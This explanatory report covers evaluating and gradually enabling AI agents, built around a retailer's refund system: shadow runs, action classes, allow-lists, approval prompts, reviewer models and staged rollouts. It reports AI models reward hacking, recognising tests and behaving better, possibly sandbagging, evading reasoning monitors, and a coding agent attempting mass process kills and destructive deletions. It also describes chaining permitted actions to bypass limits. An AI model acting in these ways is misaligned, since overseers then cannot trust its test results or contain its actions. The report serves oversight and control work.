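*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ [π(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / μ(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] × *rᵢ*

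| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *V* | The estimated average result if the new system made the decisions |
| *n* | The number of past cases |
| Σ | The sum over all those cases, numbered *i* = 1 to *n* |
| *xᵢ* | What the old process knew about case *i* |
| *aᵢ* | The action it took |
| *rᵢ* | The result, such as the cost to the retailer |
| μ(*aᵢ* \| *xᵢ*) | The probability that the old process would take that action in such a case, called the propensity |
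| π(*aᵢ* \| *xᵢ*) | The probability that the new system would take it |

The formula leaves out cases in which the new system would have acted differently from the old process. It gives more weight to actions that the old process rarely took, because each one represents similar cases in which the old process did something else.

Suppose the retailer wants to know what it would cost to offer store credit on every claim. Its old process offered credit on a random half of small claims and a random tenth of large ones, and paid cash on the rest. Of the ten small claims in the log, five received credit and cost $10 each. Of the ten large claims, one received credit and cost $60.

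- Small claims: 5 × (1 ÷ 0.5) × $10 = $100
- Large claim: 1 × (1 ÷ 0.1) × $60 = $600
- Estimate: ($100 + $600) ÷ 20 = $35 a claim

A plain average of the six claims with credit would be about $18, which is too low because five of the six were small. The weights correct for this, but they also make the estimate depend heavily on the one large claim. If that claim had cost $120, the estimate would rise to $65.

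The method fails for actions the old process never took. If the retailer had never offered credit on large claims, the log would contain only the five small ones, and the formula would give $100 ÷ 20 = $5 a claim, in effect treating every large claim as free. A longer log would not help, since it would still contain no large claims with credit. The analyst has to notice the gap and either leave large claims out of the estimate or find another way to learn about them. This is a serious limitation because the retailer is usually most interested in what the new system would do differently.

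The estimate also needs the right propensities, and people rarely choose at random. If staff offer credit mainly to customers who sound calm on the phone, and nobody records the customer's tone, the estimate will overstate how popular credit is. Joshi and colleagues want medical researchers to use off-policy evaluation more often, but caution that its assumptions may not hold in practice and that researchers need to test how much the results depend on them.

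### Agents that act in many steps

These problems grow when a task takes an agent several steps. Suppose a refund agent would ask a customer for a photograph of a broken lamp, but the employee handling the claim pays immediately, so no photograph arrives. From then on, the log describes a claim on which the employee acted, and the agent would be responding to events that its own request would have changed.

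If an agent handles each claim in five steps and has a 90% chance of matching the staff at each one, it will match them at every step on only 59% of claims. With ten steps, the figure falls to 35%. The problem is worse for the inverse-propensity estimate, because the propensities of the steps multiply. If the old process would take each of the agent's five steps with probability 0.2, only about one log entry in 3,125 follows the agent's whole path, and the estimate must give that entry a weight of 3,125.

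One way around this is to test each step separately. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million past ChatGPT conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had the new model write only the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved. After the model's release, they compared their forecasts with what happened.

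In the 13 cases where a behaviour's frequency changed by at least half and a comparison with OpenAI's usual tests was possible, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times. The usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so seven times. The method was less successful at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were better than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories, partly because many rates had barely moved.

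The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training rewarded it. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They calculate that a perfect copy of the live environment would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

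Such differences matter more for agents than for chat, because an agent depends on files, databases and other software that have changed since the original conversation. The retailer could let the agent finish its task in a disposable copy of the shop with simulated customers. The agent would get consistent results from one step to the next, but the retailer would learn how it deals with simulated customers, who may be more patient or more honest than real ones.

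### How people respond once the system is live

An evaluation-only run cannot show how customers will react to the system's decisions, because they never see them. Once the system is live, customers learn what works. If fraudsters discover wording that the refund system always accepts and send 60 such claims an hour, the retailer loses $3,000 an hour. This could happen even if the system had a 1% error rate throughout the evaluation-only run, because nobody had a reason to look for its weaknesses then. The retailer can hire people to attack the system during the run, but they will not try everything that thousands of customers would.

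The system's behaviour can also change. The customer service agent that came to favour good reviews over refund policy would have paid no refunds in evaluation-only mode, so it would have earned no good reviews.

Staff also work differently after the trial. They decide every claim while it runs, but once it ends they may see only the difficult ones, trust the system too readily and lose practice at the work they would have to take over if the system were halted.

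Medical researchers distinguish a silent trial, in which doctors don't see the AI's output, from a trial of benefit. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, explains that a silent trial can test whether data arrive reliably and whether the number of alerts is manageable. Only a study in which doctors see the output can test whether it changes their behaviour or helps patients. Joshi and colleagues treat the AI as an intervention whose effect on patients researchers should measure, ideally by assigning its use at random.

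HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for peer-reviewed evidence on medical AI after its development and included only 18 studies, weighted towards radiology and wealthy countries. They did not systematically search regulators' or suppliers' documents, so more evidence may exist outside the journals.

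### Five grades of evidence

Zhao and colleagues propose a scale for grading AI systems that help run online services. The grade depends on how a system was tested, regardless of its abilities. The same scale works for refunds.

| Grade | Type of test | What it can establish | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a design | The idea is feasible | A plan for the system |
| E1 | Benchmark | How accurate it is compared with other systems | A set of invented claims |
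| E2 | Replay of real past cases | How it handles realistic data, with the benefit of hindsight | Last month's claims |
| E3 | User study, shadow run or live use | That people use it | An evaluation-only run |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in live service | Whether results improve, and at what cost | Random assignment of claims to the system or to staff |

An evaluation-only run therefore gets the second-highest grade, E3, but that grade covers very different tests. When an engineer reads an agent's suggestions and acts on some of them, the test shows that people find the agent useful. A silent run can't show this because nobody sees the output, but unlike a replay, it shows that the system can handle live data at full speed.

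The researchers also arrange the types of test as a ladder, with a shadow run one rung below limited live operation, and argue that no claim should go beyond the highest rung tested. They apply this rule to each part of a system separately. If the retailer has used the same program for years to collect order histories, that record is no evidence about the new model that reads the histories.

A higher grade does not make up for a small or poorly run test, however. The retailer may learn more about the refund system's accuracy from a careful replay of 864,000 claims than from a silent run of 200. The grade limits the kinds of conclusion the retailer can draw, and how confident the retailer can be in them depends on the size and quality of the test.

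### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements assume that the system behaves the same in evaluation-only mode as it would live. That assumption is safe for a fixed set of rules but not for a language model that can tell the two modes apart.

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was in a test and then behaved unusually well. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model openly showed that it recognised the test in about 13% of cases, for instance by telling the tester. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals they associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some cases.

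The effect need not involve deception. Anthropic suspected that noticing a test simply made the model think more about its ethical principles, and even with the signals suppressed, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. But if a refund system became more careful whenever it noticed a trial, the retailer would still underestimate the system's error rate.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra says the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card and suspects that the model also held back on some biology tests, where its scores fell slightly. That is speculation, although an outside evaluator's finding of large improvements in the same field gives it some support. The card adds that the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Checking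 that reasoning for mentions of a test is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether the model has noticed one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rightly concludes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. More data would not solve the problem, because the rule of three applies only if the trial cases resemble the live ones. If a model misbehaves only when it believes its actions are real, a million clean decisions in a trial it can recognise provide no evidence of how often it will misbehave in live use.

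Evaluation-only mode has one advantage over an ordinary test, because its inputs are real. Williams and colleagues found that models recognised replayed real conversations as tests far less often than they recognised traditional evaluations, and about as often as they suspected a test in live use. In evaluation-only mode, the clues are more likely to come from the way the operator has set up the mode. The refund agent might notice any of these:

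- an instruction saying that this is a trial
- a missing payment tool
- a payment call that the provider rejects
- an order it decided to refund an hour ago that is still unpaid, or that an employee has since refused

The retailer can remove most of these clues by keeping the mode setting outside the model. The agent should receive the same instructions and tools in both modes and send its request to a gateway that gives the same reply either way. A read-only key behind the gateway still protects the retailer, and the agent never sees it fail. The unpaid order is harder to hide from an agent that handles the same customer twice. The retailer could end each record at the agent's decision and start the next claim without memory of it, but would then learn nothing about repeat customers.

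Staff can check whether clues remain by giving the model an even mix of unlabelled records from trial and live runs and asking which are which. If it is right much more than half the time, it can tell the two modes apart. A score near half is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might deliberately underperform on this test too.

Staff can also compare the trial with the first live decisions. If the refund system approved its usual share of about 68% of claims in evaluation-only mode, then 77% of similar claims once its payments were real, staff should return it to evaluation-only mode and find out why.

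## Enabling actions class by class

When a system does well in evaluation-only mode, the operator can group its actions into classes by their consequences and enable one class at a time, starting with the least harmful. The refund system might begin by looking up orders and issuing small amounts of store credit. Permission to pay large refunds might come months later or never.

### What makes an action risky

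Four properties matter most when sorting actions:

- reversibility, or whether anyone can restore the earlier situation
- size, or how much one wrong action costs
- reach, or how many customers, records or machines one action affects
- speed of detection, or how soon someone would notice a mistake

Slow detection can make a small action expensive. If the refund system wrongly gives away $5 of credit 12 times an hour and nobody notices for 30 days, the retailer loses $43,200. A single wrong refund of $1,000 that the finance team spots the same afternoon costs far less.

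The same action can be safe in one context and harmful in another, so a rule that lists "restart a server" as safe would allow harmful restarts as well as safe ones. Suppose the retailer's website runs on 20 servers, each at 80% of its capacity. Restarting one moves its work to the other 19, which then run at 84%. Restarting five at once leaves the other 15 with 107% of the work they can handle, and the site slows down or fails.

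Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a real case in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, tried during a long session to kill processes across about 2,000 Kubernetes Pods. Killing one stuck process would have been routine maintenance. The agent also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. An automated check caught the commands before they ran.

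The destination can matter as much as the number of targets. Uploading code to a team's private repository is normal work, but uploading it to a public one may leak it, so Anthropic's check covers the destination. A class should therefore specify the type of action, the target, the amount and the conditions, as in "restart one server while the other 19 are healthy".

### Classes for the refund system

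Every refund in the example has so far been $50. Suppose the retailer also receives 12 large claims an hour, averaging $1,000. Its classes might look like this:

| Action | If the action is wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the order history of the customer making the claim | Nothing changes | Automatic |
| Issue store credit up to $50 | The retailer can cancel the credit until the customer spends it | Automatic |
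| Refund up to $100 to the original card | The retailer can stop the payment during the delay, and may be able to reclaim it later | Delayed by an hour, with a cancel window |
| Change a delivery address | Staff can change it back until a parcel leaves | Delayed by an hour, with a notice to the customer |
| Refund more than $100 | The loss is larger, and recovery is uncertain | Approved by a person |
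| Refund to a different card | A thief may have the money | Approved by a person |
| Close an account | The customer loses access and may not come back | Forbidden |
| Change its own limits | The other controls stop working | Forbidden |

"Forbidden" applies only to the system, so staff can still close accounts. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in their position paper *The Integrator Advantage*, also advise smaller companies not to start with automatic high-value payments. They suggest that an agent prepare such records for a person to confirm. Nobody has yet tested the paper's framework in the field.

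A cancel window is most useful when mistakes are easier to spot in bulk than one at a time. The random rechecks described earlier would catch the refund fault after about 40 minutes on average, by which time the retailer would have lost $4,000. If small refunds waited an hour before payment, all 80 wrong ones would still be in the queue, and staff could cancel them. Some money would still go out if the rechecks took more than an hour to catch the fault. Customers would hardly notice the one-hour delay, because card refunds often take days to arrive.

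A delayed refund goes out unless someone cancels it, so the delay achieves nothing if no person or program checks the queue overnight. The delay also has to cover every way of triggering the action, which Railway's delay on deletions did not.

### Refusing whatever is not on the list

The software at the execution boundary can enforce these classes with an allow-list, which names the only actions it will carry out:

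```
when the system proposes an action:
    find the class that matches its type, target and amount
    if no class matches, or the class is forbidden:
        refuse the action and tell staff
    else if it would exceed a limit on rate or total:
        hold it for a person
    else follow the control for its class:
        automatic:  check for a halt, then carry it out
        delayed:    wait an hour, then do the same unless someone cancels
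        approval:   wait for a person, then do the same
```

A block-list, which names the forbidden actions and allows the rest, protects only against mistakes its author thought of. If the payment provider adds a function for paying customers in advance, a block-list written last year will let the refund system use it. An allow-list will block it, and at worst staff will have to process a few claims by hand. They can review the blocked actions each week and add any the system needs to the allow-list. Some products, such as GitHub's, let an operator set the mode for each type of action.

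A single allow-list entry can allow nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes. One user had pre-approved a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code ignores such rules when its automated reviewer is on, but Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will always be incomplete.

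A system can also ask for approval before taking an unlisted action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that lets the agent connect to expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones. This suits an engineer who is at the keyboard, but the refund system may have nobody to ask at 3 am, so it should refuse unlisted actions.

The limits, like the halt, belong outside the agent. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, language-model agents help operate X-ray instruments, which a wrong command could damage. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting the limits in the tools unless the equipment already enforces them. The tools would accept only approved classes of command, cap how fast the agent can issue them, and reject any command to a busy instrument.

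Narrow credentials protect the retailer if the allow-list has a bug. Ideally, the payment provider would issue a key that can only refund the card used for the purchase, up to $100 at a time. If the provider doesn't offer one, a gateway like the one for evaluation-only mode can apply the same restrictions.

Limits on amount and rate work together. If the system can refund at most $100 at a time and issue at most 1,000 refunds an hour, it can pay out no more than $100,000 an hour, whatever goes wrong. That is still more than twice its normal spending, but without the limit on amount, a bug that added two zeros to every $50 refund would make the system pay out about $4 million an hour.

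### Harmless actions that combine into a harmful one

An agent can do damage through a series of actions that are each within its limits. It can get around the $100 limit by paying ten refunds of $100 on a $1,000 claim. It can change a customer's address and then send a replacement for a "lost" parcel to the new address, which is a common way to steal goods. It can also leak a customer's record by reading it and then including it in an email.

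Counts of risky actions usually miss how the actions combine. For example, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, but it examined each tool call on its own.

Total limits deal with the first problem. The retailer could cap refunds at $100 per claim and $200 per customer per month, and send anything above that to a person. For the second, it could require approval for any refund or replacement within a week of an address change. The third needs a rule about where information may go, such as allowing the system to write only to the customer whose record it has read.

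Claude Code's reviewer treats a chain of commands as a single action. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the reviewer judges what the program would do. This makes it harder to hide a harmful step behind a harmless one, though a reviewer that looks at only one session will not notice a scheme spread over several.

Another approach is to give the agent fewer, larger tools. Du and colleagues recommend a single tool for taking an image at a chosen place instead of separate commands for the motors, shutter and detector. Their main reason is that agents perform worse with many low-level tools, but the change also reduces the number of ways the tools can be combined. The retailer could offer a "replace a damaged item" tool that always ships to the address on the original order, so the agent could not combine a replacement with a change of address.

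Nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. But most have to end with money, goods or information leaving the company, so the retailer should put its strictest controls on those last steps.

### What can be undone

Cancelling unspent store credit fully reverses the action, because it returns the customer's account to its earlier state. Once a mistaken refund has reached a customer's bank, the retailer can only try to make up for it, for example by asking for the money back. If 60% of customers agree and each request costs $10 in staff time, the retailer recovers an average of $20 from a mistaken $50 refund, after staff costs. Some actions cannot be taken back at all, such as emailing one customer's home address to another.

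Some actions can be truly reversed only for a limited time. Suppose customers spend 2% of their remaining store credit every hour. The retailer could still cancel 98% of wrongly issued credit after an hour, about 62% after a day and only 23% after three days. Store credit therefore belongs in a reversible class only if the retailer finds its mistakes quickly.

Reversing actions can also cause harm. Suppose the system wrongly changes a customer's address, the customer corrects it to a new address, and staff then reverse everything the system did in the past hour. The customer's parcel now goes to the old address. The software can prevent this by reversing a change only if the current value is still the one the system wrote.

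Zhao and colleagues describe STRATUS, a research system that repairs cloud services and rolls back repairs that fail. Its guarantee not to leave a service worse off holds only if nothing else changes the service at the same time, the rollback restores the earlier state accurately, and the risk of each step is bounded. The retailer cannot meet the first condition for addresses, since customers edit their own accounts. Before treating any class as reversible, staff should make some changes of that class on test accounts and check that they can reverse them.

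### Do people read approval prompts?

A person's approval protects the retailer only if that person reads what they approve. A common objection is that people who see prompts all day start approving them by reflex. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on this from their coding agents.

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first account, and 97% according to its August 2026 account. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless. An automated reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1% of real requests, and boredom cannot explain that rate. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. This suggests that they pay attention to some requests, although they may reject a plan only because they prefer another design.

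Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most testers did not refuse the command even early in a session. Engineers protecting a live service might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

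#### Replacing the person with a second model

Both companies now offer a mode in which a second model reviews risky actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can freely read files and edit those in the current project, and a classifier checks most other actions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex normally works in a sandbox enforced by the operating system, with no network access. Under auto-review, a reviewing agent decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change.

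OpenAI illustrates the effect with a sample of 10,000 actions. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three actions reached a person instead of 720.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One planted command each, 1,053 in total | 13.6% |
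| Claude Code's auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 89% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, earlier test | 52 real cases in which the agent went too far | 83% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Invented cases in which the agent goes too far | 90.3% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Invented attacks using hidden instructions | 99.3% |

Each company tested its own product, and the tests differ too much to rank the two reviewers. The 83% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 91%. The same classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

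Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have tricked their reviewer into approving harmful commands, and that it never sees what the agent does inside the sandbox. They do not consider the reviewer protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

Adding the human testers to Anthropic's classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 that the classifier let through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which makes sense only if those reviews are rare enough for people to do them carefully.

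Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy found that experienced users rely less on approval prompts and more on watching the agent. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. That may be good supervision for slow or reversible work, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

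For the retailer, the number of prompts matters most. An employee who had to approve all 1,200 decisions an hour would have three seconds for each, but one who approved only the 12 large claims would have five minutes for each. The retailer can check whether approval works by occasionally adding invented claims that staff should refuse and counting how many they catch. The program has to block payment on these claims even if an employee approves them.

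### Moving a class up or down

A class of actions can move one stage at a time from evaluation-only mode to approval by a person, then to delayed action, and finally to automatic action. The approval stage provides useful evidence of how often staff overrule the system on real claims.

Evidence for promoting a class of actions should come from that class. A system that handles $50 refunds well may still misjudge a $1,000 claim, which is likely to involve different products and more determined fraud. The required error rate should also depend on how much harm an error does. The retailer accepts a 1% error rate on $50 refunds, which is an average loss of 50 cents a decision. To keep the same average on $1,000 claims, it needs an error rate below 0.05%. Showing this by the rule of three would take 6,000 decisions without an error, or three weeks at 12 an hour.

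Rare actions take much longer to enable. Suppose closing the wrong account costs $500 in lost business and the retailer gets five requests a day. The error rate has to be below 0.1%, so the retailer needs 3,000 decisions without an error. That would take 600 days, so it is easier to let staff close the accounts.

Accuracy alone is not enough to promote a class of actions. Zhao and colleagues would also ask which of the agent's calls change anything, how the agent expresses uncertainty, and what would confirm that an action had worked or trigger its reversal. Before promoting each class, the retailer should answer these questions for it and test the limits and the halt on it.

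Any of these events would justify moving a class back to evaluation-only mode:

- the error count passes its threshold
- the system does something that its limits should have made impossible, even once
- staff overrule or reverse its decisions much more often than before
- claims arrive of a kind that the trial did not include
- someone changes the model, the tools or the refund policy

The last of these is justified even for a small change. A bad policy update caused the fault in the refund example, and a replay of past claims and a few hours in evaluation-only mode would have caught it.

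Demoting a class of actions should be easier than promoting one. A monitoring program or anyone on call can demote a class, since a mistaken demotion costs at most $1,200 an hour in extra work. Promoting a class should require the same sign-off as releasing a halt. If a class fails twice for the same reason, the second repair should have to pass a harder test than the first.

### Waymo's freeway pause

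Waymo's driverless taxis had carried passengers on city streets for years before the company began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, at first to only some riders. Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, told Baron that crashes at freeway speeds are more severe (*In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Construction sites and police operations can also differ there. Freeway driving was therefore a separate class of action, even though the same software drove the same cars.

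Waymo's cars had trouble with construction sites. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company voluntarily stopped freeway service in May 2026, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

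On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department noted that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and repairs before the new ones occurred. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company continued freeway testing with trained staff at the wheel. Rides on city streets continued as usual.

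Banning the cars only from construction zones would have been narrower, but the cars would have had to recognise construction zones, which they had just failed to do. A car can, however, tell from its map that a road is a freeway. When an operator withdraws a class of action, the control must identify that class without relying on the ability that failed.

The decision to leave city driving enabled is harder to judge. City streets have construction and police operations too. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* mentions a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including drives through emergency road closures. Waymo calls the problems largely isolated and says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Lower city speeds also make many mistakes less harmful, but none of this shows that the fault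 is confined to freeways.

Waymo decided for itself in July that its repairs were good enough, but this time the DMV will decide. Potter (2026) says in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Driving more miles would be weak proof. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to put ordinary cars into service (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the rule of three, even 50,000 miles without an incident show only that incidents happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. Most of those miles would contain no construction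 zone, so repeated tests in staged closures would reveal more about this particular fault.

### How far practice has gone

The 22 systems in the audit by Zhao and colleagues can be grouped by four levels of freedom, one of which has no systems.

| What the system may do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Give advice, which a person may act on | 14 |
| Choose its own queries and investigate, without changing anything | 6 |
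| Carry out an action after a person approves it | 0 |
| Carry out certain kinds of action without asking | 2 |

The empty row is surprising, because approval by a person is the usual step between reading and acting. The two systems at the top have narrow limits instead. Nissist follows written troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Its developers tested it with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, but did not study how to reverse its actions. STRATUS can roll back its repairs, but has been tested only on simulated incidents.

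Evidence is scarcest for the systems with the most freedom, partly because testing real actions exposes a live service to the errors being measured. The best evidence in the survey comes from Narya, an older system without a language model. It predicts which machines in a cloud service will fail and takes preventive action. Its developers were able to measure the results in live use over fifteen months because Narya chooses from a small set of actions with measurable results.

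Zhao and colleagues advise starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically, and expect agents to gain many narrow permissions rather than one broad one. In the refund system, small store credits fit that description best. The system would issue them many times an hour, a program can check each one against the policy, and the retailer can cancel any the customer has not spent.

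## How limited exposure bounds the damage from errors

After the retailer chooses a class of actions to enable, it must decide how many customers to start with. If a new version of the refund system handles 5% of claims, a fault in it can affect only 5% of claims at a time. But limiting exposure does not always reduce the financial loss in the same proportion, because exposure also affects how soon anyone notices the fault.

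### A formula for the damage

Suppose the new version has the refund fault. A monitoring program raises an alarm after *k* visible errors, and someone then needs a time *R* to stop the version. The damage is

cost = *c* × (*k* + *N* × *s* × *p* × *R*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Cost of one error | $50 |
| *k* | Errors needed to raise the alarm | 8 |
| *N* | Decisions an hour across the whole service | 1,200 |
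| *s* | Exposure, the share of decisions the new version makes | 100% or 5% |
| *p* | The new version's error rate | 10% |
| *R* | Hours between the alarm and the stop | 0.5 |

The second term in the brackets is the number of errors the version makes during the response.

- Full exposure: $50 × (8 + 1,200 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5) = $3,400
- 5% exposure: $50 × (8 + 1,200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5) = $550

Exposure is 20 times lower in the second case, but the damage is only about six times lower. The first eight errors cost $400 either way, because the alarm triggers only after eight errors. The eighth error comes after four minutes at full exposure and after 80 minutes at 5%. Lower exposure reduces only the loss during the response, from $3,000 to $150.

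Limited exposure is most useful when the response to an alarm is slow. If the alarm halted the system instantly, the fault would cost $400 at any exposure. If nobody answered the alarm for 12 hours, the fault would cost $72,400 at full exposure and $4,000 at 5%.

### When the damage does scale with exposure

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to trying new software on a small share of traffic, uses a simple model in which damage is proportional to exposure. If a version that fails 20% of requests runs on 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Google assumes that finding and reversing the fault takes about the same time at any exposure.

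Limiting a faulty version to 5% exposure cuts its cost to a twentieth if staff find the fault in a daily review. Over 24 hours, the faulty version costs $7,200 at 5% exposure, compared with $144,000 at full exposure.

Limited exposure also reduces losses when staff can recheck only a fixed number of decisions. At full exposure, a team that rechecks 60 decisions an hour needs about 40 minutes to find four errors, and by then the retailer has lost $4,000. At 5% exposure, the new version makes only 60 decisions an hour, so the team can check them all. The team still needs about 40 minutes to find four errors, but those are the only errors the new version has made, and they cost the retailer $200.

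The monitoring program has to count the new version's errors separately. If the old version handles the other 95% of claims with its usual 1% error rate, the rate for the whole service rises only to 1.45%. An alarm set at eight errors in 200 decisions across the service would take about 17 hours on average to go off, and the new version's errors would cost about $5,000 by then.

The program also has to compare the number of errors with the number of decisions, since even a healthy version reaches eight errors after about 800 decisions. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix handled this. Standard statistical tests are designed for a single check after a fixed number of cases. An early check can miss a small fault, and a late one lets a large fault do harm in the meantime. Netflix's developers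 therefore checked repeatedly, but repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied ten times as data accumulate, raises a false alarm about 19% of the time.

Netflix used sequential tests, which keep the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit no matter how often someone checks the results. These tests end a trial sooner when a fault is severe than when it is mild. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops such tests for counts of events, including software errors, which is close to what the retailer needs.

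### A fault that stayed small for weeks

Low exposure can hide a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Users' complaints looked like normal variation at first. Anthropic tries changes on small groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

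On 29 August, a routine change to how the servers shared work misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests, up from 0.8% originally. The share could rise because nobody had set 0.8% as a limit. Anthropic began to deploy a fix on 4 September.

The share of requests also understated how many people were affected. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Similarly, if the retailer assigns 5% of claims to the new version at random, a customer who makes ten claims has a 40% chance of getting it at least once. Assigning customers instead of claims limits the fault to 5% of customers, but those customers get the new version every time.

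### How long a stage should last

A small stage can miss a rare fault. As in an evaluation-only run, if a fault affects a share *q* of claims, the chance that it does not appear in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For example, if the new version mishandles claims for orders that customers paid for partly with a gift card, and these make up one claim in 500, that chance is 0.998ⁿ.

| Length of the stage at 5% exposure | Decisions | Chance of missing the fault |
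|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 89% |
| 8 hours | 480 | 38% |
| 1 day | 1,440 | 6% |
| 2 days | 2,880 | 0.3% |

By the rule of three, the stage needs about 1,500 decisions to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%. That takes 25 hours at 5% exposure and 75 minutes at full exposure. A fault that crashes the program on every claim will appear on the first one, so even a very short stage will catch it.

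Staff may not notice a fault even after it has caused errors. The gift-card fault raises the error rate from 1% to about 1.2%, which is too small a change to detect from one day's error count. To find it, staff would have to read the errors one by one and notice that two or three involved gift cards.

A stage should also cover the conditions that matter. Google notes that some faults appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet time can miss them. It also warns against judging a 30-minute trial by errors per hour, because that figure includes errors from before the trial began. The retailer should compare the two versions over the same hours, because weekend claims may differ from Monday's.

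The length of a release varies widely. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) mentions that Apple's App Store can release an update over seven days. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) reports that Microsoft takes two to three weeks to release new software for that service, which carries web traffic to customers' applications, but used to send customers' own settings around the world in five to ten minutes.

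A longer stage is not always more informative. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that most research on gradual releases concerns ordinary software. When a model's inputs are changing, the comparison shifts during the trial, and a version retrained on recent data may have learned from the same bad data it was supposed to correct. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends barring an agent from changing itself during a trial, so that the version being tested stays fixed.

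### Hard caps on amount and rate

If the alarm fails, the response never starts, so the formula sets no limit on the loss. A hard cap still limits the loss by stopping payments at a fixed amount, whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

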